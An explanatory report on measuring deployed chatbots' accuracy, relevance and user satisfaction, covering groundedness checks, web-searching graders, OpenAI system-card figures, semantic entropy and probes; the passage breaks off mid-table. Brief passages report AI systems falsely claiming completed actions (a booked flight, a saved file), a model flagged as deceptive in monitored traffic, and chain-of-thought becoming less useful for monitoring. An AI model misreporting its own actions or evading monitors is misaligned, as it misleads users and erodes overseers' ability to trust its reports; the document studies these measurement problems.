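# Evaluating deployed chatbots: live accuracy, relevance and user-satisfaction metrics, and what they cannot show

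## What does it mean to evaluate a chatbot while people are using it?

A chatbot is a computer program that answers people in conversation. Most chatbots now run on a large language model, a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to write a likely continuation of whatever it receives. Companies and public bodies use chatbots to answer customers, citizens and staff. To find out how good the answers are, they commonly score real conversations, known as live traffic, for accuracy (whether the answer is true), relevance (whether it addresses the question) and user satisfaction (whether the person is content with it). Repeating these measurements while the system is in use is called monitoring.

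Evaluating a chatbot while people are using it means judging its answers without a prepared set of correct ones, since nobody knew beforehand what people would ask. Operators instead compare the answers with the documents the chatbot drew on, use another language model to judge them, or look at how users behave. An answer can pass any of these checks and still be wrong.

### One question, from the phone to the log

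Organisations that want a chatbot to answer from their own material often use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system fetches documents and a language model writes an answer from them. *GOV.UK Chat*, a public record by the UK's Government Digital Service (GDS), describes each step in one such chatbot as it stood in October 2025.

The record's sample question is "How do I apply for a UTR?" (a personal tax reference number). A user types it into the government's app. Software scans the text for anything that looks like an email address, phone number or bank card number, and rejects the question if it finds one. This question passes and is stored in a database. One model converts it into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a search engine uses those numbers to find similar passages among about 700,000 taken from some 100,000 government web pages. A language model,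 at that time Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, drafts an answer from the passages. A language model then checks the draft for tone, quality and anything that amounts to advice. The app shows the answer only if it passes, with links to the source pages and a reminder to check them.

| Item | What it consists of | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Question | The typed text | The user and the operator's AI team |
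| Retrieved documents | Passages from government pages | The operator; the user gets links to the pages |
| Answer | The text that passed the filter | The user and the operator's AI team |
| Log entry | Question, answer and the model's intermediate outputs, kept for 12 months | Members of the AI team with permission |
| Automated scores | Quality and safety flags | The AI team |
| User's reaction | Follow-up questions, any rating, leaving the app, and whatever the user does next | The user; the operator sees only the part inside the app |

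GDS's *GOV.UK Chat* privacy notice adds that Anthropic has no access to the conversations, because its model runs inside accounts that GDS controls. It also warns that clearing the chat history removes it only from the user's phone. The server copy stays until the 12 months are up.

Not every operator keeps this much. OpenTelemetry, a standard for recording what software does, has log fields for users' messages, the chatbot's replies, and an evaluator's score and label, such as "relevant" or "incorrect". But its *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* makes recording the message text opt-in, while the standard recommends recording the number of tokens (word fragments) in and out. A team that never turns on text recording can track the length of its chatbot's answers but has no text to score.

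The last row of the table matters most for what follows. The taxpayer may apply and get the number, or may lose an afternoon because the answer pointed to the wrong form, but either result happens outside the app. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) makes the same distinction between a transcript, the record of what the system wrote and did, and an outcome, the state of the world afterwards. A flight-booking program can end its transcript with "Your flight has been booked" when no reservation exists. The operator can check the reservations database in that case, but usually has no database to check for a question about tax forms.

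### Four measures of the same answer

In practice, evaluators also rely heavily on groundedness, alongside accuracy, relevance and satisfaction. Groundedness, also called faithfulness, is whether the documents the system was working from support the answer.

A chatbot's answer can be grounded and relevant and satisfy the customer without being true. AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses*, a manual page from Amazon's cloud-computing business, describes an imaginary bank whose help text gives the monthly fee for a checking account as $10. Suppose the bank raised the fee to $12 last week and nobody updated the text. A customer asks for the monthly fee, the chatbot replies that it is $10, and the customer clicks the thumbs-up and leaves. The answer is false, but it is grounded because the help text supports it, it is relevant because it gives the figure the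 customer asked for, and the customer is satisfied.

Other replies to the same customer produce other patterns:

| Reply | Accurate | Grounded | Relevant | Customer's likely reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The monthly fee is $10." | No | Yes | Yes | Satisfied |
| "The monthly fee is $12." | Yes | No | Yes | A little less satisfied |
| "The late-payment charge on a credit card is 23.99%." | Yes | Yes | No | Annoyed |

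The second row is the awkward one for an operator. The only reply that would have helped the customer fails the groundedness check.

Something similar to the first row happened with a commercial product. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) tested research tools that the big legal publishers sell to lawyers. One of them, LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI, gave an answer based on *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, an abortion case that the US Supreme Court overruled in 2022. The link under the answer led to a different case, which was real, still stood, and described *Casey*. A program that compared the answer only with the linked document would probably have passed it. The reverse also occurs. A true statement about the right to same-sex marriage that cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case on another subject, is accurate but unsupported by its source.

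Operators and researchers use these words differently, which can change the scores they report. AWS describes its grounding check as a test of whether a response is "factually accurate based on the source", which this report calls groundedness. Magesh and colleagues call an answer correct only if it is both true and relevant, and "grounded" only if it rests on law that is in force. Their sense of "grounded" is stricter than the one used in computer science and in this report. Scores also depend on whether evaluators count claims or whole answers. If one of an answer's ten claims is false, the answer is 90% accurate when claims are counted, but it is marked wrong when whole answers are counted.

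Unlike accuracy and relevance, user satisfaction describes the person. Users report it with a thumbs up or down or a rating from 1 to 5, or the operator infers it from behaviour, such as whether they rephrase the question or give up. A bank customer who does not know about the fee increase can sincerely report being satisfied.

### Testing beforehand and monitoring afterwards

Accuracy is the only one of the four measures that needs ground truth, meaning a verified answer or outcome to compare the chatbot's answer with. Ground truth is almost never available when the chatbot answers. If the system already had a verified answer, it could display that and skip the language model. Sometimes the right answer depends on facts about the user that the user never typed, and sometimes it emerges weeks later, when an office accepts or rejects an application. An expert can establish the right answer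 by hand, but slowly. For their set of just over 200 legal questions, Magesh and colleagues had to read each answer and follow its citations into the case law. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) also include missing ground truth among the barriers they collected from practitioners for the US standards institute NIST in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*.

Offline evaluation means running the chatbot, apart from live use, on a fixed set of questions for which someone has already worked out what a good answer contains. GDS, for instance, keeps sets of user questions, each paired by its team with an "ideal answer". According to hamel.dev's *How are evaluations used differently in CI/CD vs. monitoring production?* (2025), a practitioner's guide, the sets that developers run after each change to the software are small, often 100 or so examples, covering core features, known edge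 cases and previously fixed bugs. Because the questions stay the same, a drop in the score suggests that the latest change is responsible, although some of the drop may be chance, since a language model can answer the same question differently each time.

For live traffic, the guide recommends scoring a sample of conversations later, using methods that need no reference answer. Usually that means an automated judge, a second language model instructed to score the first one's answers. Since a sample gives only an estimate, the guide also advises tracking the margin of error around each score.

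| | Offline evaluation | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Chosen in advance | Whatever people ask |
| Right answers | Worked out in advance | Usually missing |
| Who meets the errors | The developers | The users, before the operator knows |
| Main weakness | The test may not resemble real use | The scores rest on stand-ins for the truth |

Anthropic has a similar comparison, which lists "ground truth" as both an advantage and a drawback of monitoring. Both entries are right, because they use the term in different senses. Live traffic is ground truth about use, since it shows what people ask, how they phrase it and where they give up, but it doesn't show whether the answers are correct. An operator who confuses the two senses will trust the accuracy chart far too much.

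In practice, each method informs the other. When monitoring turns up a kind of question that nobody had thought to test, someone works out the right answer and adds the question to the offline set. In *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), GDS explains that it uses both methods and also has experts review the logs. But evaluators can add an error from live traffic to the test set only if something first draws their attention to it.

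### Scoring before the user reads the answer, and after

An automated score can arrive at two moments, and what an operator can do with it depends on which.

A service that scores an answer before delivering it can block the answer if the score is too low. In Amazon's service, the operator sets minimum scores for grounding and relevance, such as 0.7. With the setting BLOCK, the user gets a stock message instead of any answer that scores below a minimum. With the setting NONE, the service delivers the answer anyway and only reports what it detected. A higher minimum blocks more unsupported answers. With the stricter of the two versions that AWS offers, it will also block some harmless answers, because that version lowers the score for any information the source does not state, including reasonable inferences and conversational phrasing.

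Live checks can also delay answers. Chatbots usually display an answer piece by piece as the model writes it. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes two ways to check an answer as it streams. In synchronous mode, the service holds back each piece until it has been checked, which slows the answer down. In asynchronous mode, the service displays each piece immediately and checks it in the background. If the check finds a problem, it cuts off the rest of the answer, but by then the user has read the beginning. Irrelevance is even harder to catch in time, and AWS warns that an irrelevant answer can appear in full before it is marked.

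Scoring an answer after delivery can't change what the user has already read and perhaps acted on, but the findings may help the operator spare the next user the same problem. Because nobody is waiting for the score, the operator can use a slower and more expensive automated judge, or a person.

Checking answers before delivery still does not supply the missing ground truth, because the filter compares each answer with the same documents the chatbot used. The $10 answer would pass at any sensible threshold, and it would pass again that evening when a judge checked the day's log against the same help text.

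### Right or wrong, satisfied or not

An answer can be right or wrong, and the user can be satisfied or dissatisfied with it, so every conversation falls into one of four groups. The operator receives different information from each group.

| | User satisfied | User dissatisfied |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer right** | Praise or silence, both deserved | A complaint about a correct answer, for example one with unwelcome news |
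| **Answer wrong** | Praise or silence, neither deserved | A complaint that points to a real error, if the user bothers to make one |

Complaints come from the right-hand column, and even there they are patchy. Anthropic describes user feedback as sparse, self-selected and tilted towards severe problems. A wrong answer that satisfies the user produces no complaint and looks the same as a success in the log. If the error surfaces later, the user may not connect it with the chatbot, or may have no easy way to report it.

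An operator can't work out exactly how many wrong answers satisfied users from the overall accuracy and satisfaction figures. In an invented set of 1,000 conversations, 850 answers were right and 800 users were satisfied. With these totals, all 150 wrong answers could have gone to dissatisfied users, or all 150 could have gone to satisfied users, in which case the 200 dissatisfied users had all received correct answers. In general, if a share *a* of answers is right and a share *s* of users is satisfied, the share of conversations with both a wrong answer and a satisfied user lies between max(0, *s* − *a*) and min(*s*, 1 − *a*). Narrowing that range requires checking correctness and satisfaction on the same conversations, and most operators do not know *a*.

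*MonitrLLM* (Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues, 2026) collected 194 usable ChatGPT conversations from college students over two weeks, each with a satisfaction rating from 1 to 5 and the student's note on how it had gone. The mean rating was 4.19, yet 45 of the conversations (23.1%) had failed at what the student was trying to do. The students chose which conversations to submit, so this figure does not estimate how often ChatGPT fails in general. One student rated a conversation 4 after 16 follow-up exchanges and wrote that the answers were "helpful, but wasn't accurate about 10% of the time". An operator with only the transcript and the rating would have counted that conversation as a success.

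Even this study could record only the failures that students noticed, because Ojewale and colleagues counted a conversation as failed only when the student's own note or rating indicated it. They found factual errors in just seven conversations, which had a mean rating of 3.57, compared with 2.60 for conversations in which the student kept re-prompting without getting a usable result. The researchers suspect that some of the seven students noticed only part of what was wrong, and they treat seven as a minimum because students who believed a false answer would not have reported it.

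## How is accuracy measured without an answer key?

Automated methods estimate a chatbot's accuracy without an answer key by looking up the facts, comparing the answer with the document it came from, asking again to see whether the reply changes, or looking for signs of uncertainty in the model. Each method uses a substitute for ground truth, so it misses any error that the substitute shares with the answer.

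### Checking every claim on the web

A long answer usually mixes true and false statements, so evaluators split it into claims before judging it. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) breaks a biography written by a language model into single facts and checks each one against Wikipedia, while newer graders search the whole web.

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, describes one such procedure in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a report on its tests of the new model. A language model first lists the factual claims in an answer that bear on the question. Software then groups the claims into batches of ten and gives each batch, with the original question and answer, to another copy of the model, which searches the web and marks each claim true, false or unsure. The share of claims with errors is the claim-level error rate, which OpenAI calls the hallucination rate. A hallucination is a false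 statement that a model presents as fact.

Splitting an answer into claims already involves judgement. Take the sentence "John Fowler and Benjamin Baker designed the Forth Bridge, which opened in 1890 and carries road traffic." The last part is wrong, because the bridge carries trains. Counting the two designers as one claim gives three claims and an error rate of 33%, while counting them separately gives four claims and a rate of 25%. Neither count is mistaken, but error rates from graders who split differently are not comparable, even on identical answers.

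A grader marks a claim "unsure" when web sources neither confirm nor refute it, which is common for local or very recent matters. Suppose a grader marks 90 of 100 claims true, 4 false and 6 unsure. The error rate is 4% if unsure claims count as correct, 4.3% if the evaluator drops them, and 10% if they count as errors. When customers mostly ask about obscure topics, this choice can affect the measured error rate more than the choice of model does.

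Reputable sources also disagree. Most reference works call the Nile the world's longest river, but some researchers have measured the Amazon as longer. A grader that must choose between true and false tends to accept whichever view its search returns first, so it may pass an answer that flatly states one view and fail an answer that states the other. A fourth verdict, "disputed", would help because the grader could then count an error only when the answer omits the dispute.

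Omissions are harder to detect, because claim checking covers only what the answer contains. Suppose someone asks how much paracetamol an adult can take in a day, and the chatbot gives the correct limit without mentioning that many cold remedies also contain paracetamol. The answer scores 100% because every claim in it is true, but the user may still take too much.

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Long-form factuality in large language models*, tried to give credit for completeness. They choose a number *K* of true claims that a reader would want. They then combine precision *P*, the share of claims that are true, with recall *R*, the number of true claims divided by *K* and capped at 1:

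F1@K = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

With *K* = 8, an answer of two claims, both true, scores 0.40. An answer of eight claims, seven of them true, scores 0.88. The formula penalises brevity, but it counts any true fact towards *K*, relevant or not. Adding a sentence about who first made paracetamol would raise the score, even though the answer would still lack the warning. To catch that omission, someone has to write an answer key beforehand that lists what a good answer must contain. HealthBench, a test of medical answers that OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes, works this way, with a separate marking scheme for each of its 5,000 conversations.

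### OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT

In August 2025 OpenAI used a web-searching grader to compare four models on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, with browsing switched on. The two new models were gpt-5-thinking, which reasons at length before it answers, and the faster gpt-5-main. The other two were their predecessors, o3 and GPT-4o. Although the prompts were realistic, this was an offline evaluation. The error rates and counts of correct claims below come from OpenAI, and the last column is calculated from them.

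| Model | Claims with a minor or major error | Answers with at least one major error | Correct claims per answer | Wrong claims per answer (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 | 0.3 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 | 0.6 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 | 1.0 |

The claim-level rate includes minor errors that the answer-level rate leaves out. This largely explains how o3 could average more than one wrong claim per answer while only 22.0% of its answers counted as bad, although errors also cluster in the worst answers. For gpt-5-thinking, only 4.8% of answers counted as bad, but about one claim in 22 was wrong in some way, and a typical answer contained seven or eight claims.

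To test the grader, OpenAI had people independently assess claims that the grader had extracted. The people and the grader agreed 75% of the time on whether a claim was factual. OpenAI inspected the disagreements by hand and concluded that the grader tended to be better than the people at finding errors, which OpenAI took as a reason to rely on the grader.

This is plausible, because Wei and colleagues got a similar result with their own web-searching grader. It agreed with human markers on 72% of about 16,000 claims, and when the researchers rechecked 100 of the disagreements, they sided with the grader in 76.

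Still, OpenAI's explanation may account for only part of the disagreement. The grader and the people disagreed on 25% of claims, but the grader marked at most 12.9% of any model's claims wrong. If the validation sample resembled the main one, errors that only the grader spotted would make up at most about half of the disagreements. The rest would be claims that people thought false and the grader passed. The explanation could account for more of the disagreements if the sample contained unusually many errors, but the card doesn't give the sample's size or make-up.

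This doubt affects the absolute rates more than the ranking. A grader that made the same kinds of mistakes on all four models would probably still rank gpt-5-thinking first. An operator can correct the absolute rate if it knows how often its grader errs in each direction, but a single agreement figure doesn't provide that information.

Error rates were lower on public test questions. OpenAI also ran five models, including o3, on FActScore's requests for biographies and on LongFact, a set of questions written by a language model. OpenAI reported that, with browsing on, all five had claim-level error rates between 0.6% and 5.7%. On the prompts modelled on ChatGPT traffic, o3's rate was 12.7%. The grading procedures may have differed, so this isn't a clean comparison, but an operator that quotes a benchmark's error rate as if it described its own live traffic is probably understating its errors.

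### Errors per claim and errors per answer

If a model gets each claim wrong with probability *p*, independently of the others, then an answer with *n* claims contains at least one error with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 8 claims and a 3% error rate per claim, that is 1 − 0.97⁸, or about 22%.

| Error rate per claim | 4 claims | 8 claims | 16 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 8% | 15% |
| 3% | 11% | 22% | 39% |
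| 10% | 34% | 57% | 81% |

If 3% of a model's claims are wrong, cutting the number of claims per answer from eight to four halves the share of answers that contain an error, from 22% to 11%, even though the error rate per claim stays the same.

Real errors are not independent. A chatbot that confuses two people with the same name will get the birthplace, employer and date of death wrong together. If each answer contains eight claims, a 3% claim-level error rate could affect as few as 3% of answers, if every claim in those answers were wrong, or as many as 24% (8 × 3%), if no answer had more than one error. So for answers of *n* claims, a claim-level error rate of *p* only narrows the answer-level rate to between *p* and *np*.

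Answer length also affected OpenAI's figures. Dividing the number of correct claims per answer by the share of claims that were correct gives about 7.8 claims per answer for GPT-4o and 6.5 for gpt-5-main. Wrong claims per answer fell from about 1.0 to 0.6. Roughly a third to two-fifths of that fall came from making fewer claims, and the rest came from a higher share of them being correct. Answers from gpt-5-main also contained about one fewer correct claim.

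Which rate to use depends on the decision. The answer-level rate matters to a person following a visa procedure, who needs the whole answer to be right. The claim-level rate is fairer for comparing a terse model with a wordy one. OpenAI published both in August 2025, along with the number of correct claims. A model can't easily improve all three figures by saying less, because shorter answers usually contain fewer correct claims.

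### What the later system cards measured

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (December 2025) reported that answers with errors were 30% less common with GPT-5.2 Thinking than with GPT-5.1 Thinking. That figure reflects a fall from 8.8% of answers to 6.1%, with web search on and reasoning effort at its maximum. Without search, the rate fell much less, from 12.7% to 12.0%. OpenAI also notes that the models used to detect the errors may make errors themselves.

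In the system card released the same day, OpenAI more modestly describes GPT-5.2 Thinking as on par with its predecessors or slightly better. It also reports a hallucination rate below 1% with browsing in each of five subject areas, including tax and law. This rate and the 6.1% rate can both be right if the first is per claim and the second is per answer. At 0.8% per claim, an answer with eight independent claims has about a 6% chance of containing an error.

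Comparing successive system cards is risky even for a single model. According to the news site Aigazine, the December card reports that GPT-5 Thinking made errors in 1.1% of claims and major errors in 7.3% of answers. The August figures were 4.5% and 4.8%. If Aigazine has the numbers right, the claim-level rate fell by three quarters in four months while the answer-level rate rose by half. A change in the prompts, the grader or the way the grader splits answers into claims is a more likely explanation than an update to the model.

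In 2026 OpenAI turned to harder questions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), from May, uses three sets of prompts:

- conversations heavy in factual content
- conversations that users had flagged as containing factual errors
- difficult medical, legal and financial questions

OpenAI warns that the resulting rates do not show how often errors occur in ordinary use. The answer-level rate also now counts any factual error, whereas before it counted only major ones.

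In the launch announcement, OpenAI reported these results as relative improvements over GPT-5.3 Instant, with 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims on the high-stakes questions and 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims on the flagged conversations. Relative figures don't show the starting rate, since a fall from 20% to 9.5% and a fall from 2% to 0.95% are both reductions of 52.5%.

Shorter answers may account for some of the drop in false claims. DataNorth's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 Instant* reports that the new model's answers use roughly 30% fewer words. If OpenAI counted false claims without dividing by total claims, a model that made 30% fewer claims at the same error rate would make 30% fewer false ones. The share of claims that were false would then have fallen by about 32% on the high-stakes questions and 10% on the flagged conversations. But the answers may not have been shorter on these prompts.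 On HealthBench, the new model's answers were longer, averaging 1,922 characters against 1,724 for the old one.

OpenAI corrects HealthBench scores for length because longer answers have more chances to earn marks. An answer loses 2.99 points out of 100 for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. Answer-level error rates are biased towards short answers, and the card describes no correction for this.

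Flagged conversations can also bias a comparison against the model that produced them. Two models might each get 10% of questions wrong, but not the same 10%. If both are tested only on the questions the first model got wrong, the first will fail nearly all of them and the second perhaps one in ten. The second will then look ten times better, even though the two are equally accurate overall. How far this affects the comparison of GPT-5.5 Instant with GPT-5.3 Instant depends on how many of the flagged answers came from GPT-5.3 Instant. The set also leaves out errors that no user noticed.

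OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September, tests factual accuracy only on flagged conversations. The grader checks whether the new model makes any error, and also whether it repeats the specific error the user flagged. The second check is useful because a person has already identified that claim as false, which provides a small piece of ground truth. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was significantly less likely to repeat the flagged ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), from October, also lists only flagged cases under hallucinations. These two cards give an outsider less information about how often ChatGPT is wrong on a typical question than the August 2025 card did.

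OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists an "internal hallucination benchmark" with rates of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The benchmark almost certainly measures false statements about what the model can do ("I have saved the file"), not errors about the world, so it probably doesn't show how to measure accuracy without an answer key. It appears among the results on alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its makers and users intend. The accompanying text describes a test in which Astra was three times less likely to misstate its own capabilities, which is close to the 2.9 ratio between the two rates.

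The figure was also unstable. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, used archived copies of the page to trace it from 4.2% down to 2% and back to 4.2% within about a day. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the exact version of the model, the software around it and the test run. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy pointed out that the system card omits even the number of test items. How much a change means depends on that number, because a rate of 4.2% has a margin of error of about 2.8 percentage points either way on 200 items, but about 0.6 on 5,000.

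### Checking claims against the retrieved documents

An organisation whose chatbot answers from its own documents can skip the web search and check each claim against the passages that the system retrieved. The score is

groundedness = supported claims / all claims

A judge reads the passages and decides whether they support each claim, contradict it or do not mention it. Only supported claims count towards the score.

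An outdated page can support a false answer, as with the bank's $10 fee, and counting claims shows how far groundedness and accuracy then differ. Suppose a town council's web page still lists a resident's parking permit at £60 a year, although it now costs £85. The page also has correct information that applicants need proof of address and a vehicle registration document, and that the council posts permits within five working days. A resident asks what a permit costs and how to get one, and the chatbot repeats the page. Its answer makes four claims, one each for the fee, each of the two documents, and the delivery time. The page supports all four, so groundedness is 4/4, or 100%. Accuracy is only 3/4, or 75%, because the fee is wrong, and a resident who relies on it will pay £25 too little.

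Now suppose the chatbot adds that residents can pay by card, which is true but not on the page. Groundedness drops to 4/5, or 80%, while accuracy rises from 75% to 80%. An operator tuning the chatbot for groundedness would remove this true sentence and keep the false one, which is on the page.

A web-searching grader might catch the wrong fee if it found the council's new price list. But it might instead find the old page, or another site that copied it, and pass the answer. A simpler safeguard is to log when someone last checked each retrieved page, and to treat prices and deadlines from pages not checked recently as unverified, regardless of the answer's groundedness score.

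Groundedness scores also don't detect search errors. If the search engine fetches the rules for business permits when the user asked about another kind of permit, and the chatbot repeats them faithfully, the score is still 100%. An answer that quotes the general rule but leaves out the exception in the next paragraph also scores 100%.

Very short or evasive answers also score well, because they make few claims that need support. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi et al., 2025) deals with this problem in a benchmark of answers based on long documents. Its judges first disqualify any answer that doesn't properly address the request, then check the rest for support.

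### Asking the same question several times

A language model's answers to a repeated question tend to agree when the fact appeared many times in its training data, and tend to vary when the model is guessing. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) turned this tendency into a score in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. Entropy measures how spread out a set of possibilities is, and semantic entropy measures how spread out the answers are in meaning, ignoring differences in wording.

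The system asks the model the same question several times, say ten. A second model then sorts the answers into groups, putting two answers together if each implies the other, so that "1931" and "It opened in 1931" share a group. If *pᵢ* is the share of answers in group *i*, the semantic entropy is

*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ*

Suppose the question is when a bridge opened. If all ten answers give 1931, *H* is 0. If four give 1931, three give 1934, two give 1938 and one gives 1929, *H* is about 1.28. If no two answers agree, *H* reaches its maximum for ten answers, 2.30. The operator picks a threshold and treats answers with a higher *H* as doubtful.

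Farquhar and colleagues tested how well the score separates wrong answers from right ones. In pairs of one wrong and one right answer, the score indicated more doubt about the wrong one 79% of the time, averaged over their tasks and models. The figure would be 50% for guessing, and it was 69% for the same calculation without grouping by meaning.

The method finds errors that change from one attempt to the next but, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge, it can't find an error that the model makes every time. Someone could ask the council's chatbot about the permit ten times and get £60 each time, for an entropy of 0. A popular misconception that the model absorbed in training would go undetected for the same reason. The method can also raise false alarms, since ten requests for a good restaurant in Lyon may bring ten different but sound suggestions.

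Long answers take extra work to check, because two long texts almost never mean exactly the same thing. The system has to split the answer into claims, write questions that each claim would answer, and ask the model each question repeatedly. With eight claims, three questions per claim and five attempts at each question, checking one answer takes 120 short generations.

### Reading the model's internal state

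While a language model writes, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, for every word fragment. These sometimes carry information about whether the model is recalling something or making it up. A probe is a small program that reads them. In the simplest kind, the activations form a list *h*, the probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results, and a standard formula turns the sum into a probability of error:

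probability of error = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*·*h* + *b*))

Here *w* is the list of weights and *b* is a constant. Developers find both by training the probe on text in which someone has already marked the errors, so the method needs ground truth, but only once, in advance.

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Balcells Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) built probes for long answers. They trained the probes on other models' answers in which a language model with web search had marked invented names, dates and citations. On Meta's open-weight Llama-3.3-70B, the probe ranked a wrong item above a right one about 90% of the time. Semantic entropy did so 71% of the time and required far more computation.

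A probe can flag a possible error while the model is still writing the sentence, which neither web checking nor repeated sampling can do. But it inherits any mistakes in its training labels, and a probe trained to detect invented names will miss a bad inference from real ones. If the model has learned a falsehood thoroughly, or copied one from a retrieved page, its activations may look much as they do when it is right. The operator also needs access to the activations, which a company or public body that rents a model over the internet usually doesn't have.

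Some models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and a judge with access to that text can compare it with the answer. OpenAI ran such judges on large samples of traffic from tests before the release of GPT-5.2 Thinking, and they marked the model as deceptive 1.6% of the time. That category covers invented facts and citations, answers more confident than the reasoning behind them, and false reports of having used a tool. The 1.6% isn't a rate of inaccuracy, because it includes false reports of tool use and misses honest mistakes, where the answer matches the reasoning.

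This source of evidence may be getting weaker. In April 2026 OpenAI updated the same card to report that GPT-5.2 Thinking's reasoning was somewhat less useful for monitoring than GPT-5 Thinking's. OpenAI also found a further decline from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, though mostly in tests that told the model to evade its monitors.

### Cost and speed

The methods differ in price, which determines how much traffic an operator can check. The estimates below use OpenAI's launch prices for GPT-5.2, which were $1.75 per million tokens read and $14 per million written, with 90% off for input the model has already processed. They are based on a 300-token answer with eight claims, drawn from 3,000 tokens of documents. The estimate for the web check is based on 30,000 tokens of web pages and 2,000 tokens of grading.

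| Method | Rough cost per answer | When the score is ready |
|---|---|---|
| Web check of each claim | 8 cents, plus search fees | Usually after the user has read the answer |
| Groundedness | 1 cent | Soon enough to block the answer |
| Semantic entropy, ten samples | 5 cents, plus the comparisons of meaning | After at least one more round of answering |
| Probe | Close to nothing once trained | While the answer is appearing |

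For a service that gives a million answers a day, web-checking all of them would cost about $80,000 a day, and checking a random thousand would cost $80. To save money, the operator can run a cheap method on every answer and send only the suspicious ones to the web grader. That finds more errors per dollar, but the error rate among suspicious answers is a poor guide to the rate among the rest, so the operator still needs the random thousand to estimate an overall rate. The answer about the £60 parking permit doesn't look suspicious, so it would reach the web grader only through the random sample.

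## How is relevance measured, and what does it leave out?

A chatbot that answers from documents needs two relevance scores, one for whether the retrieved documents bear on the question and one for whether the answer addresses it. Evaluators compute the answer's score by measuring text similarity or by using an automated judge. Both methods can give a false answer the highest score, and both assess relevance only to the question as typed, which may not express what the user meant.

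### Relevant documents and relevant answers

Suppose a city gives home insulation grants to households with an income below £31,000 a year, and a resident asks its chatbot, "Who can get a home insulation grant?" Scoring the documents the chatbot retrieves separately from its answer helps the operator locate a fault.

| Retrieved documents | Answer | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant: the eligibility page | Relevant | None visible, though the answer may be false |
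| Relevant: the eligibility page | Off the point: the scheme's history | The language model passed over the passage it needed |
| Irrelevant: how to lay loft insulation | Off the point: advice on laying it | The search engine missed the right page, or no such page exists |
| Irrelevant: how to lay loft insulation | Relevant: an income limit | The model supplied the limit from memory or made it up |

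The error in the last row is the easiest to miss because the resident gets a plausible answer to the right question. *AI Assurance* (2026), a testing strategy for business systems, warns of answers like this, which sound relevant but are false because the search retrieved the wrong documents. A groundedness check should catch the invented limit.

A judge usually scores the retrieved documents by marking each passage as useful or not. One common summary of these marks is context precision. *ragR* (Rehman, Lu and colleagues, 2026) defines it by working out, for each useful passage, what share of the passages from the top of the list through that one are useful, and then averaging those shares. If the first and fourth of five passages are useful, the shares are 1/1 and 2/4, and the score is 0.75. If only the first is useful, the score is a perfect 1, even though the other four passages are irrelevant.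 Context precision therefore rewards putting useful passages first and doesn't measure how much irrelevant text comes with them.

A chatbot's search can find the right document but return the wrong part of it. In *Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts*, Brabant (2026) tested a chatbot at the telecoms company Orange on 96 questions for which staff had marked the supporting passages in advance. Whether the search found the right document had almost no correlation with how people rated the answer (0.05, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). The share of the marked words that the search retrieved correlated more strongly with the ratings, at 0.35. Some of the documents ran to 14,000 words, so a log entry showing that the search found the right one is weak evidence that the model saw the sentence it needed.

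### Three ways to score the answer

The cheapest method uses an embedding model, the kind that turns questions into lists of numbers for GOV.UK Chat's search. The evaluator converts the question and the answer and compares the two lists by their cosine similarity:

cos(*a*, *b*) = *a*·*b* / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the lists number by number and adds up the results. The bottom multiplies their lengths. Lists that point the same way score 1. When a question is compared directly with its answer, repeating the question's words tends to raise the score. "Many residents ask who can get a home insulation grant" would probably score well, even though it tells the resident nothing.

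An automated judge with a rubric reads the question and answer and picks a grade from written descriptions, so the score depends heavily on whether those grades take factual accuracy into account. Brabant's five-point rubric gives 5 to a factual, relevant answer with the right amount of detail, 2 to a factually incorrect answer and 1 to an off-topic one. Rehman and colleagues use three grades (1, 0.5 and 0) and tell raters to judge relevance separately from correctness. A false but on-topic answer would get 2 out of 5 under Brabant's rubric and full marks under Rehman and colleagues' rubric. Both rubrics were meant for people, but an operator can give an automated judge the same text.

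Es, James and colleagues (2023), in *Ragas*, a set of measures for retrieval-augmented chatbots, work backwards from the answer. A language model reads the answer alone and writes *N* questions that it would answer. If the answer addresses the original question, the new questions should resemble it. With *E*₀ as the original question's list of numbers and *Eᵢ* as the list for generated question *i*,

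answer relevance = (1/*N*) Σ cos(*Eᵢ*, *E*₀)

Real lists contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the resident's question becomes (3, 4), and the chatbot replies, "Households with an income below £31,000 a year can get the grant."

| Question generated from the answer | Numbers | Similarity to (3, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is eligible for the grant? | (3, 4) | 1.00 |
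| What is the income limit for the grant? | (4, 3) | 0.96 |
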